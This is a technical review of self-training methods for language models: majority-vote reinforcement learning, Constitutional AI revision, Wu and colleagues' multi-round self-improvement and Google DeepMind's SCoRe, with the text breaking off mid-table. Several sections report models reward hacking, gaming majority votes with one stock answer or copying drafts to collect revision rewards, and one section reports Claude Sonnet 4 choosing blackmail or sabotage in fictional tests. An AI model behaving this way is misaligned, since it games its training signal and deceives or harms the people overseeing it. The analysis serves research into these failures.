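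The differences between filters are also small. Every HumanEval+ score is a whole number of problems out of 164, and SantaCoder solves 17 with Binary and 13 with Compile. The results appear to come from single runs. Randomly reversing 5 per cent of an external filter's decisions cut the share of the starting HumanEval score that remained after five rounds from 23 to 4 per cent, but reversing 20 per cent left 26 per cent. It is hard to see why more errors would help, so chance differences between runs may be larger than many of the gaps in the table.

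Much of the damage also came too early for recursion to explain it. Without a filter, SantaCoder fell from 28 solved problems to 15 in the first round and to 12 by the fifth. A perfectly fitted model would not change in an unfiltered round. Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 61 solved problems to 43 after one round without a filter, and to 20 after one round with the Compile filter. Selecting for compilation cannot explain a decline either, because every correct program compiles, so removing programs that don't compile should raise the share of correct ones.

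The fine-tuning procedure itself is a likely cause. Final training losses were mostly between 0.02 and 0.06 per token, so the models gave a typical training token a probability of about 94 to 98 per cent. This suggests that they had memorised a small dataset, or that the dataset was very repetitive. Training a model on 5,000 human-written programs with the same settings would have separated the effect of the procedure from that of self-generated data, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

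The external filters were weak because neither checked whether a program did what the prompt asked. Compile did raise the share of programs that the researchers count as executable. In a check of 500 programs, it was 35 per cent after five rounds without a filter and 89 per cent after ten rounds with Compile. But this count includes programs that stopped because a software library was missing, and only 4 and 11 per cent, respectively, ran without an error. A filter that ran unit tests on each program would test external verification much better.

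None of the main arms received fresh human data. In a separate experiment, the researchers added 250 verified external examples, about 5 per cent of the total, to each round's filtered programs. The model kept 18 per cent of its starting score, compared with 25 per cent without the examples and 36 per cent with neither the examples nor a filter. Given the variation between runs, this is weak evidence that the examples did harm, but they clearly did not prevent the model's score from falling.

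The claim that self-filters become "rubber stamps" also needs better evidence. Song and colleagues report that Binary's acceptance scores rose while correctness fell, which suggests that the model became more confident in worse code. But this doesn't show that the scores became uniform, as the theorem requires. Binary always keeps the top quarter, so its pass rate would be the same whether or not it still distinguished good programs from bad ones.

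### Rewards from the model's own votes

In reinforcement learning, the same reweighting happens in many small steps. Developers can train a model without an answer key by having it answer each question many times and rewarding the answers that agree with the majority. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using 16 mathematics problems per step and 32 answers per problem.

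At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training set. With two of three training sets, the peak matched that of training with correct answers. With the third, DAPO (about 17,000 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, then collapsed. Accuracy declined similarly with one of the other sets after more than two passes through the data.

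During the collapse, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both rose suddenly. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Agreement between answers was a useful sign of correctness at first, but a model that always gives the same answer also gets perfect agreement.

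He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how the vote changes a model's answers to a single problem. The majority answer gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, so the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the majority's odds by exp(1/β). If each new policy becomes the next reference and the majority stays the same, the odds grow by this factor each round. In the limit, the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start, though it keeps the relative frequencies of the different lines of reasoning that lead to it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result and calls this convergence on one answer model collapse, whether or not the answer is right.

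Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, the right answer 30 per cent and other answers 20 per cent. At β = 1, three full rounds raise the wrong answer to 95 per cent and leave the right one with less than 3 per cent. About 40 per cent of 32-answer batches would then not contain the right answer, so even if a developer switched to a correct answer key, those batches would have nothing to reward.

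He and colleagues observed this sharpening when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Its preference changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Why the gains turn into a collapse

Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately would not make accuracy rise and then fall. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 70 per cent of problems, and it gives that answer 60 per cent of the time. On the other problems, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is 48 per cent. If the model converged on its initial most common answer to every problem, accuracy would rise to 70 per cent and stay there. Accuracy on the training problems could then fall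 only if the most common answer changed from right to wrong on some of them.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the share of majority answers that were correct declined steadily before performance dropped sharply. Removing the wrong majority answers from the training signal stabilised performance. This identifies a cause, but it is a remedy only for someone who already has the correct answers.

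Training can change many majorities at once because all the problems share the same weights. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that a parameter that shifts all answers in the same way, such as toward a preferred value or format, receives a signal from the votes on every problem, while a parameter that affects only one problem receives a signal from that problem alone. In the paper's experiments, removing this shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and adding it back caused collapse. Collapse also worsened with more training problems and with a more varied starting model. The theory is less useful for forecasting, since its predictions underestimated collapse and were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

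*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an example of a shared bias. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. In one, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0. In another, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All the sampled answers agreed, so each received the full reward. The model could still solve the problems, but it failed to give its solutions as final answers. A developer could check for this without an answer key by counting how often unrelated questions receive the same final answer.

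Other self-given rewards fail in other ways. He and colleagues compared five of them on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Slow decline |
| Distance of next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Low entropy at each token | Repetitive text |
| High average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

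Each additional token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number below 1, so the third reward favours short answers. The last two average over tokens, and a model can improve the average by adding predictable repetitions. This is degeneration in the sense used earlier, but here the reward encourages it.

### What delays the collapse

A KL penalty towards the fixed starting model ought to help, but only if it is strong enough. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001. If the starting model gives some stock answer one time in a million, switching to it completely would produce a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8, and so a penalty of 0.014 at this coefficient. Perfect agreement gives a reward of 1, so the switch would raise the net reward on any problem where agreement is below about 98 per cent. At a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty would be 1.38, and the switch would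 never raise the net reward. This calculation counts only the final answer and ignores that a rare answer gets no reward until it wins a vote. A stronger penalty would also hold back improvements.

He et al. varied the KL penalty, the sampling temperature, the batch size and the number of answers per problem. These settings affected when the decline began, but nearly every run eventually declined. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

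Stopping early is a simpler remedy. Shafayat and colleagues recommend a small validation set with known answers, so the developer can keep a version of the model saved before the decline. This still requires some human labels, but fewer, and it limits how long self-training can continue.

Small training sets also help. He et al. found that they change the policy locally instead of shifting it as a whole, and that training on them avoided collapse even when all the initial majorities were wrong. This fits the finding that a shared bias becomes more dangerous as the number of problems grows. Self-given rewards are therefore better suited to test-time training, in which a developer briefly trains a model on the problems it has to solve, than to long training on large datasets.

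Training on wrong votes can still improve a model. When He and colleagues trained a model on single problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Its more confident answers to those two happened to be right, and sharpening made it give them more often. Early gains are therefore weak evidence that the votes are accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says researchers have not settled when label-free training works, and notes that earlier studies traced some gains to spurious rewards or to test problems in the model's earlier training data.

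*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews other remedies, including checking answers with external tools, giving confident votes more weight, and ordering problems by difficulty. It criticizes these methods for treating wrong votes as a fixed property of the data, even though the votes get worse during training.

He and colleagues consider external checks more promising for long training runs. Running a program or checking a formal proof is often much easier than writing one, and the checker doesn't change when the model does. Their preliminary experiment with rewards of this kind showed steady improvement without the usual collapse. However, a fixed checker catches only the errors it tests for. A compiler rejects invalid code as reliably in round fifty as in round one, but it also accepts a valid program that solves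 the wrong problem.

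## Fine-tuning on critiqued and revised answers

Revision can produce answers that the model would almost never give as a first draft, whereas filtering only selects from answers it has already written. A single round of training on revisions can therefore change the model much more than a round of training on filtered answers. The best-known method of this kind is Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2022.

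### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They began with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone, so it would help with almost anything. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model wrote the rest.

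In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommended an app. The researchers prompted the same model to identify what was harmful in the draft, and its critique was that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then prompted it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised against the idea. They repeated both steps on the latest revision until each prompt had four revisions. In each round, they randomly chose one of 16 principles and worded both instructions around it. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they added worked examples to the prompt.

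They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model, rather than the model that had written the drafts, on the results for one pass through the data. Each example paired the original prompt with a revision and left out the draft and critique, so the new model learned to give the revised answer directly. To preserve helpfulness, they added two unrevised answers from the drafting model for each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

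In the earlier notation, K is now an average over the 16 principles and the critiques the model might write, and the nth revision follows pKⁿ. The paper describes the training set in two ways. The introduction mentions only the final revisions, which follow pK⁴, while the methods section includes the revisions from all four steps, which follow the average of pK, pK², pK³ and pK⁴. With the invented reviser from the medical example, 63 per cent of the revisions would be refusals under the first description and 47 per cent under the second. The helpful answers would make up 60 per cent of all training examples under the first description and 27 per cent under the second. The researchers also compared models trained on revisions "up to and including" the nth, which fits the second description better.

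A model wrote every answer in this training set, including the helpful ones, though people supplied many of the prompts, the principles and the worked examples. Training only on model-written answers would be risky if repeated over many rounds, but Bai and colleagues ran the supervised stage once, starting from weights that Anthropic had trained largely on human text.

### What each revision changed

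Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions with preference models, which they had trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, and the helpfulness score fell. Some of that drop was intended, because all the test prompts were designed to elicit harmful answers. An answer that refuses to help with a break-in, for example, is less helpful to the person planning it.

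The researchers warn that these scores become less reliable at high values. In the samples they read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. Most of the change in the abstracts that GPT-5.5 revised also came in the first step or two.

In samples from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. Asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well for large models and somewhat worse for small ones. Most of the improvement apparently came from the instruction to remove harmful content. A bad critique would do more damage in a logic puzzle, where it can lead the model to change a correct answer.

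Bai and colleagues wanted the supervised stage to shift the model's distribution so that the later reinforcement learning would need less exploration. Crowdworkers rated the fine-tuned model as more helpful and more harmless than the pre-trained one, and as more harmless but less helpful than the model that drafted the answers. How much fine-tuning reduced the variety of the model's answers is unknown. The researchers expected more principles to produce more diverse answers, but they did not study this quantitatively. The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores.

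### Boilerplate in the reinforcement-learning stage

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then used the preference model's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

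Training for too long made the model overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. This is called Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The phrase presumably scored well in some answers, and training then spread it to others where it made little sense. The goblin references in OpenAI's models spread in a similar way.

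When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave its choice a probability close to 100 per cent. As one remedy, the researchers moved these probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent before training the preference model, and found that the final model gave less extreme answers.

This helps because limiting the label shrinks the difference in reward between the two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference model that fits a probability of p for one answer over another gives them rewards that differ by log(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for p = 0.99 but only 0.41 for p = 0.6. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds between the two answers by exp(difference/β). At β = 1, that factor is 99 for the confident label and 1.5 for the limited one. For this pair, limiting the label has the same effect as raising β about elevenfold.

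The boilerplate appeared after optimisation against a learned reward, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuning on revisions causes the same problem. But if developers used answers containing boilerplate as drafts for another round, it would enter the next training set unless the reviser removed it.

### Revision in Anthropic's current training

Anthropic kept using models to write their own training data in its character training. Claude generated the data and ranked its own responses by how well they matched a set of traits, according to the company's description quoted in Willison (2024). Human researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

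Anthropic has since replaced the short list of principles with a long document that explains the values it wants its models to have. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, lists several Claude models among its contributors, so earlier models have helped write the standard by which later ones revise. In a post introducing the document, Anthropic says that Claude uses it to construct many kinds of synthetic training data for future versions, including conversations, responses that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible responses. The loop therefore now extends across generations of commercial models, although the post does not give the proportion of training data that is synthetic.

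Anthropic also warns in the constitution that teaching Claude even quite a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. For example, if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might generalise this into a habit of protecting itself instead of meeting the user's needs. A reviser that adds the same cautious sentence to every answer could have a similar effect.

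A recent experiment shows how much the rewriting step can matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce behaviour such as blackmail and sabotage in fictional tests that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved this way in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 answers to similar scenarios, filtered to exclude the bad behaviour, lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

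The researchers then built a smaller dataset in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and improved each prompt, then wrote an answer. Finally, it reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Training on this data reduced the rate to about 1 per cent. Without the step that improved the prompts, the rate was 2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, but without the final rewrite it was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training.

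These results suggest that filtering for correct behaviour is a poor substitute for revising the answers. The filtered answers often ignored the unethical option, while the better answers gave reasons for rejecting it. If such reasons are rare among the drafts, a filter that checks only behaviour will not make them common. The comparison does not completely separate the effects of filtering and revision, because the two datasets also contained different scenarios. The misalignment rate also measures only the shift that the trainers wanted, so a model could score perfectly while giving everyone much the same advice.

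### A replication on Llama 3 8B

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Zhang first fine-tuned it on a general set of instructions and answers so that it could hold a conversation. The model then answered harmful questions from Anthropic's published data, criticised its answers and revised them. Of the about 11,000 resulting conversations, Zhang used 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for testing.

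In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o picked the answer that better fitted a principle. Zhang left out the roughly 3 per cent of cases in which GPT-4o did not pick one, then used DPO on about 5,000 of the resulting pairs to produce the final model.

Harmful prompts from the HEx-PHI test set succeeded against the starting model 71 per cent of the time and against the final model 42 per cent of the time. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10, the average score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang suggests the model lost points by declining toxic questions, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because MT-Bench asks about ordinary subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding.

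Most of the drop was in the follow-up answers, whose average score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. The average for first answers fell only from 6.84 to 6.63, a difference that could easily be chance with 80 questions. The model may have lost some of its ability to continue a conversation, or its first answers may have ended badly and made its follow-up answers worse.

Some answers ended very badly. In one, the model thanked the user for using the chatbot, wished them a great day with a smiley, and offered further help, then kept repeating the offer and good wishes. Zhang found that many of the revised answers in the supervised training data contained repeated emojis, and concluded that the model had learned to repeat itself from them.

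A small change in probabilities can cause such a loop. If the model adds another farewell with probability p after each one, it writes p/(1 − p) more on average, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 99 at p = 0.99. Earlier repetitions also tend to make the next one more probable, so a model that starts repeating may never stop.

Zhang's explanation is plausible but untested. Training a second model on the same revisions without the emojis would test it. Answers cut off at a length limit could also have taught the model not to stop. It is also unclear how much DPO contributed, since Zhang reports the loops only for the final model. DPO was unlikely to correct them anyway, because the principles given to GPT-4o concerned harm, and a repeated farewell is harmless.

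### What the looping farewells show

Zhang calls the result model collapse, but the evidence supports degeneration. The paper does not report how varied the model's answers were before and after training, so it cannot show that rare answers disappeared. The failure also appeared after one pass through the two stages, rather than building up over many rounds. However, in the second stage the model did learn from answers written by a version already trained on its own revisions, so a fault in the first dataset could have reached the second.

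Zhang's broader conclusion is that self-improvement is an emergent property, meaning that models acquire it only above a certain size. A study of one model can't establish this, and the comparison with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model involves much more than size:

| | Bai and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 52 billion | 8 billion |
| Harmful prompts with revised answers | 182,831 | about 10,000 |
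| Helpful answers mixed in | 270,592 | none mentioned |
| Judge of harmlessness | a model from Anthropic | GPT-4o |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 182,831 | about 5,000 |
| Second-stage method | reinforcement learning | DPO |

The missing helpful answers may well explain the lower MT-Bench score, because Zhang's revised data had no examples of how to answer ordinary questions. To test for emergence, a researcher would have to train several sizes of one model family by the same recipe. They would also have to train each size on cleaned data, since a small model might produce messier revisions but learn just as well from good ones.

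### Cleaning the revisions

Zhang had suggested that a stronger model could clean the revisions before training. A later student project at Stanford, which Zhang describes in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, did this with GPT-4o-mini. The model was prompted to keep only one copy of each repeated sentence, remove emojis and stray foreign characters, and delete unfinished final sentences, without adding content or making refusals weaker or stronger.

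Zhang cleaned both the revised answers used for supervised fine-tuning and the answer pairs used for DPO. The pairs were cleaned too because a model trained on clean revisions might still produce some repetition and then learn from it.

Training on the cleaned data ran smoothly. During DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model did rose from 31.6 to 67.6 per cent. The low starting figure probably reflects ties, since the two models are identical before the first update. Entropy fell only from 1.199 to 1.136, which Zhang contrasts with the fall towards zero expected in a collapse.

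These curves cannot show that the loops are gone. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the curves describe how the model rates text from the cleaned dataset. Loops occur when the model generates its own text and each farewell becomes part of the input for the next. A model can rate clean text sensibly and still loop. Zhang notes that the new curves match the healthy portion of those from the original run, which produced the looping model.

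Cleaning is a sensible remedy, but it is unproven. Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, attack success and repetition, including the share of answers whose final sentence or four-word sequence had already occurred, but gives no results for any of them and concedes that the model may still repeat itself. The new run also used 9,844 preference pairs, almost twice as many as the original, so better test results alone would not have shown that cleaning was responsible.

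A successful result would also be only partly self-improvement, because outside models did part of the quality control, with GPT-4o-mini editing the answers and GPT-4o judging them. Zhang had planned to compare this approach with simple rules for removing repetition but did not run the comparison. A rule that strips emojis and duplicate sentences would need almost no compute and would not introduce another model's stylistic tendencies.

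### Accuracy over several rounds

The Constitutional AI experiments ran the revision procedure once. The self-improvement study by Wu and colleagues provides evidence about several rounds, although their models did not revise their answers. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the dataset's solutions in the first round and on the model's own answers in later rounds, after checking those answers against the answer key. The study therefore covers selection and refitting, the two parts of the loop that follow revision.

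The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after the first round, and the best result it reached in later rounds with each method. The problems are common-sense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming tasks (MBPP). "Coverage" is the percentage of sampled answers from the first-round model that were correct.

| Model and task | Coverage | After round 1 | Supervised | DPO | Alternating |
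|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CSQA | 82.8 | 65.4 | 72.2 | 73.4 | **74.1** |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 39.8 | 41.6 | **53.9** | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 16.7 | 5.9 | **8.1** | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, MBPP | 53.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | **23.6** | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B, CSQA | 87.5 | 73.4 | 77.8 | **79.9** | 79.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 62.7 | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | **72.8** |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 14.3 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | **17.6** |
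| Mistral 7B, MBPP | 62.9 | 35.2 | 35.8 | **37.0** | 36.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, CSQA | 82.5 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 79.0 | **80.5** |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.2 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | **73.3** |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 28.1 | 15.3 | **18.7** | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | 54.5 | 44.2 | 44.8 | **46.4** | 45.6 |

Every method improved every score, though some gains were tiny. On MBPP, for example, a gain of 0.6 percentage points means three more problems solved out of 500. The figures are also slightly inflated because Wu and colleagues picked the best round by its test score. Accuracy usually levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds.

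Wu and colleagues recommend DPO or alternation when coverage is above 50 per cent, and supervised fine-tuning otherwise. This rule fits 11 of the 12 rows, with Mistral on MATH as the exception. But the coverage figures are hard to reconcile with the scores. Llama 2 apparently answered MBPP problems correctly in 54 per cent of random samples, but only 19 per cent of the time with greedy decoding. The paper's appendix refers in one place to the training set. If coverage was measured on that set, this might explain the gap, since models do better on questions they have trained on.

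### Self-improvement reversal

To find out whether the models had learned to solve harder problems, Wu and colleagues took the test problems that a later Mistral model solved and the first-round model failed, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once.

One problem is to find how many grams of crisps a person can eat without exceeding a daily calorie target. In the first two rounds, greedy decoding gave 1,050 grams, although the bag weighs only 300. The correct answer, 48, already appeared among the sampled answers, and greedy decoding produced it in a later round. Training had raised the probability of a solution the model could already find.

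This test is not very informative for the common-sense questions, because they have only five options. Random guessing would find the right option at least once in 16 attempts 97 per cent of the time, and almost always in 64. The evidence is stronger for mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, and it is consistent with the sharpening that Qi and colleagues found in logic puzzles.

Wu and colleagues found that, under all three training methods, answers became less varied in wording, meaning and, for mathematics, the equations used. Solutions became more similar both among correct answers and among incorrect ones, so the removal of many different mistakes does not fully explain the decline. DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than supervised fine-tuning did.

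Transfer to unfamiliar problems depended on the method. The researchers trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell over the rounds with supervised fine-tuning and with alternation, but rose with DPO. They argue that even the DPO result hides a decline, because the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. Their measure of the gap is

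(accuracy at level 1 − accuracy at level 5) / accuracy at level 1.

The relative gap between accuracy on easy and hard problems can widen without any loss on hard ones. If accuracy rises from 50 to 60 per cent at level 1 and from 10 to 11 per cent at level 5, the gap grows from 80 to about 82 per cent of level 1 accuracy, although the model has improved at both levels. A wider gap therefore does not establish the researchers' claim that DPO improved performance on easy problems at the expense of hard ones.

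Wu and colleagues got a different result with a larger model, Llama 2 70B. They ran the alternating method for five rounds, updating only a small set of added weights. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked in the fourth round and variety fell, as before, but accuracy on MATH now rose. They suggest that the ability to transfer emerges with size. Training only the added weights is another possible reason, because it restricts how far training can change the model. The fall in variety looks like the more general finding for these methods, while the loss of transfer may apply only to particular combinations of model and training.

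The choice of training data can matter as much as the method. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. In the Sonnet 4 experiments, training on 3 million tokens of revised advice worked as well on the original tests as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling those tests, and it gave better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

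## Training a model to revise its own drafts

Constitutional AI leaves the draft out of the training example. Developers can instead keep the draft in the model's input and train the model to write the revision. This trains the revision step K, and the model can still revise its answers after training.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) reports two ways that training a model to revise its own drafts can fail. The model can learn to correct the mistakes of the older model that supplied the training drafts, but not its own. It can also learn to leave its drafts unchanged.

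### Imitating successful corrections

The researchers worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash and the competition problems in MATH. After the model solved a problem, they told it that its solution might contain an error and instructed it to correct the error, "if any". They gave the same instruction whether the solution was right or wrong, so the model had to judge its own work.

In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. In its draft, the model correctly multiplied 4, 6 and 8 to get 192, but gave the remainder as 1. In its revision, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, and reached the correct answer, 3.

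The researchers used the model's own attempts to build two kinds of training set. For STaR, an existing method of filtered self-training, they kept only the cases where a revision turned a wrong answer into a right one, and they ran three rounds. For paired fine-tuning, they matched wrong solutions with right solutions to the same problem and trained once. The right solution did not have to be a revision of the wrong one. They also tried each method with extra examples in which both solutions were right.

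The table gives results on 500 test problems. The last two columns show the percentage of all problems where revision corrected a wrong answer or made a correct answer wrong. SCoRe is the researchers' own method.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Ruined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
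| Paired fine-tuning | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired fine-tuning with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, revision made the model's answers worse. It made 30 per cent of the correct drafts wrong and corrected only 10 per cent of the wrong ones. After training with STaR, the share of correct drafts made wrong rose to 35 per cent. This may be partly because every STaR example begins with a wrong draft, so the training data includes no cases in which the model should keep its answer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because basic paired fine-tuning also used only wrong drafts, and the model it produced made far fewer correct drafts wrong.

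Adding right-to-right examples to STaR nearly stopped revisions from making right answers wrong, but it also halved the number of wrong answers they corrected. With paired fine-tuning, the same addition produced an extreme case of behaviour collapse, in which revisions never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

### Old mistakes and new ones

Paired fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y′ | x, y) over drafts y written by the starting model. After training, the model revises drafts that it wrote itself. Because the same network writes both drafts and revisions, training it to revise also changes the mistakes in its drafts.

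Suppose 80 per cent of the old model's wrong drafts contain arithmetic slips and 20 per cent misread the question. A reviser that repairs half of the slips and 5 per cent of the misreadings repairs 41 per cent of these drafts. If the new model makes fewer slips and the proportions reverse, the same reviser repairs only 14 per cent of its wrong drafts.

Kumar and colleagues tested for this mismatch during paired fine-tuning by having the model revise a fixed set of drafts from the starting model and a set from the model in training. As training went on, the model corrected more of the fixed drafts, including slightly more of those for problems outside the training set, but its success at correcting its own drafts fell substantially.

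A programming experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro had a similar result. After paired fine-tuning, Gemini could repair 59.8 per cent of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3 per cent. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs for HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 per cent. That drop is only three problems out of 164 and could be chance, but the model's improved skill at repairing PaLM 2's programs clearly did not carry over to its own.

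Off-policy training uses outputs from an earlier or different model, as paired fine-tuning does. On-policy training draws new drafts from the current model throughout. This removes the mismatch between the drafts used in training and those the model now writes, but it does not prevent behaviour collapse.

### Why models stop editing

To see how much the models revised their solutions, the researchers measured the edit distance between the two attempts and divided it by their combined length. The base model sometimes rewrote large parts of a solution, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing.

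Even a small edit can make a correct answer wrong, for example by changing one digit. Kumar and colleagues describe the STaR models as overly conservative, yet the version trained without right-to-right examples made about a third of its correct drafts wrong. Edit distance is therefore useful for detecting copying but is a poor measure of the quality of the edits.

The researchers next tried on-policy reinforcement learning and rewarded only the second attempt. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by improving a weak draft or by writing the best answer first and copying it. Copying is also easier to learn. The untrained model could have raised its second-attempt accuracy from 41.4 to 52.6 per cent by repeating its first answer.

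A model that rarely changes its answers produces few successful corrections for reinforcement learning to reward, so the behavior is hard to reverse.

A loop that trains on unchanged drafts gets no benefit from revision, and it still slowly loses rare outputs through refitting.

### How SCoRe discourages copying

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) trains on the model's current drafts in two stages. Let y₁ be the draft and y₂ the revision, and let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first stage uses the objective

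maximise E[r(y₂) − β₂ KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))].

This KL penalty applies only to the draft and keeps it close to what the starting model would write. For mathematics, its coefficient, β₂, was 0.1, ten times that of the ordinary KL penalty that also applies during training. Because the draft can hardly improve, the model has to increase its reward by writing better revisions.

The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

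maximise E[r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α(r(y₂) − r(y₁))] − β₁ × (the KL penalties on both attempts).

The researchers set α to 10 and β₁ to 0.01. Before the penalties, the total rewards are:

| Draft | Revision | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

These totals seem to encourage a model to write a wrong draft and then repair it. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus affects only the training of the revision.

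Kumar and colleagues say the bonus emphasises revisions that change whether an answer is right, but the formula suggests that it simply gives the second attempt more weight. For any given draft, a right revision earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the draft was right (2 against −9) or wrong (11 against 0). Without the bonus, the difference is 1. On average, the bonus therefore acts like multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11, which makes the KL penalty on that attempt 11 times weaker relative to the reward.

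The model again stopped changing its answers when the researchers counted the reward for the second attempt toward the first as well, with α reduced to 1.

### Where the gains came from

The study's headline gain of 15.6 percentage points on MATH compares how much accuracy changed between the first and second attempts before training (−11.2 points) and after it (+4.4 points). Most of the gain came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The untrained model corrected 23 wrong answers and made 79 correct ones wrong, while the SCoRe model corrected 29 and made 7 wrong. A model that copied every draft unchanged would have gained 11.2 of the 15.6 points, so only the remaining 4.4 are evidence that the model learned to correct itself.

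SCoRe also improved accuracy on the first attempt, but ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers improved it slightly more, to 61.8 per cent. A developer who uses SCoRe gets 64.4 per cent after two attempts, compared with 61.8 per cent after one attempt by the single-answer model. The single-answer model's accuracy fell to 59.4 per cent when it revised its answers.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of SCoRe to test whether each was necessary:

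| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
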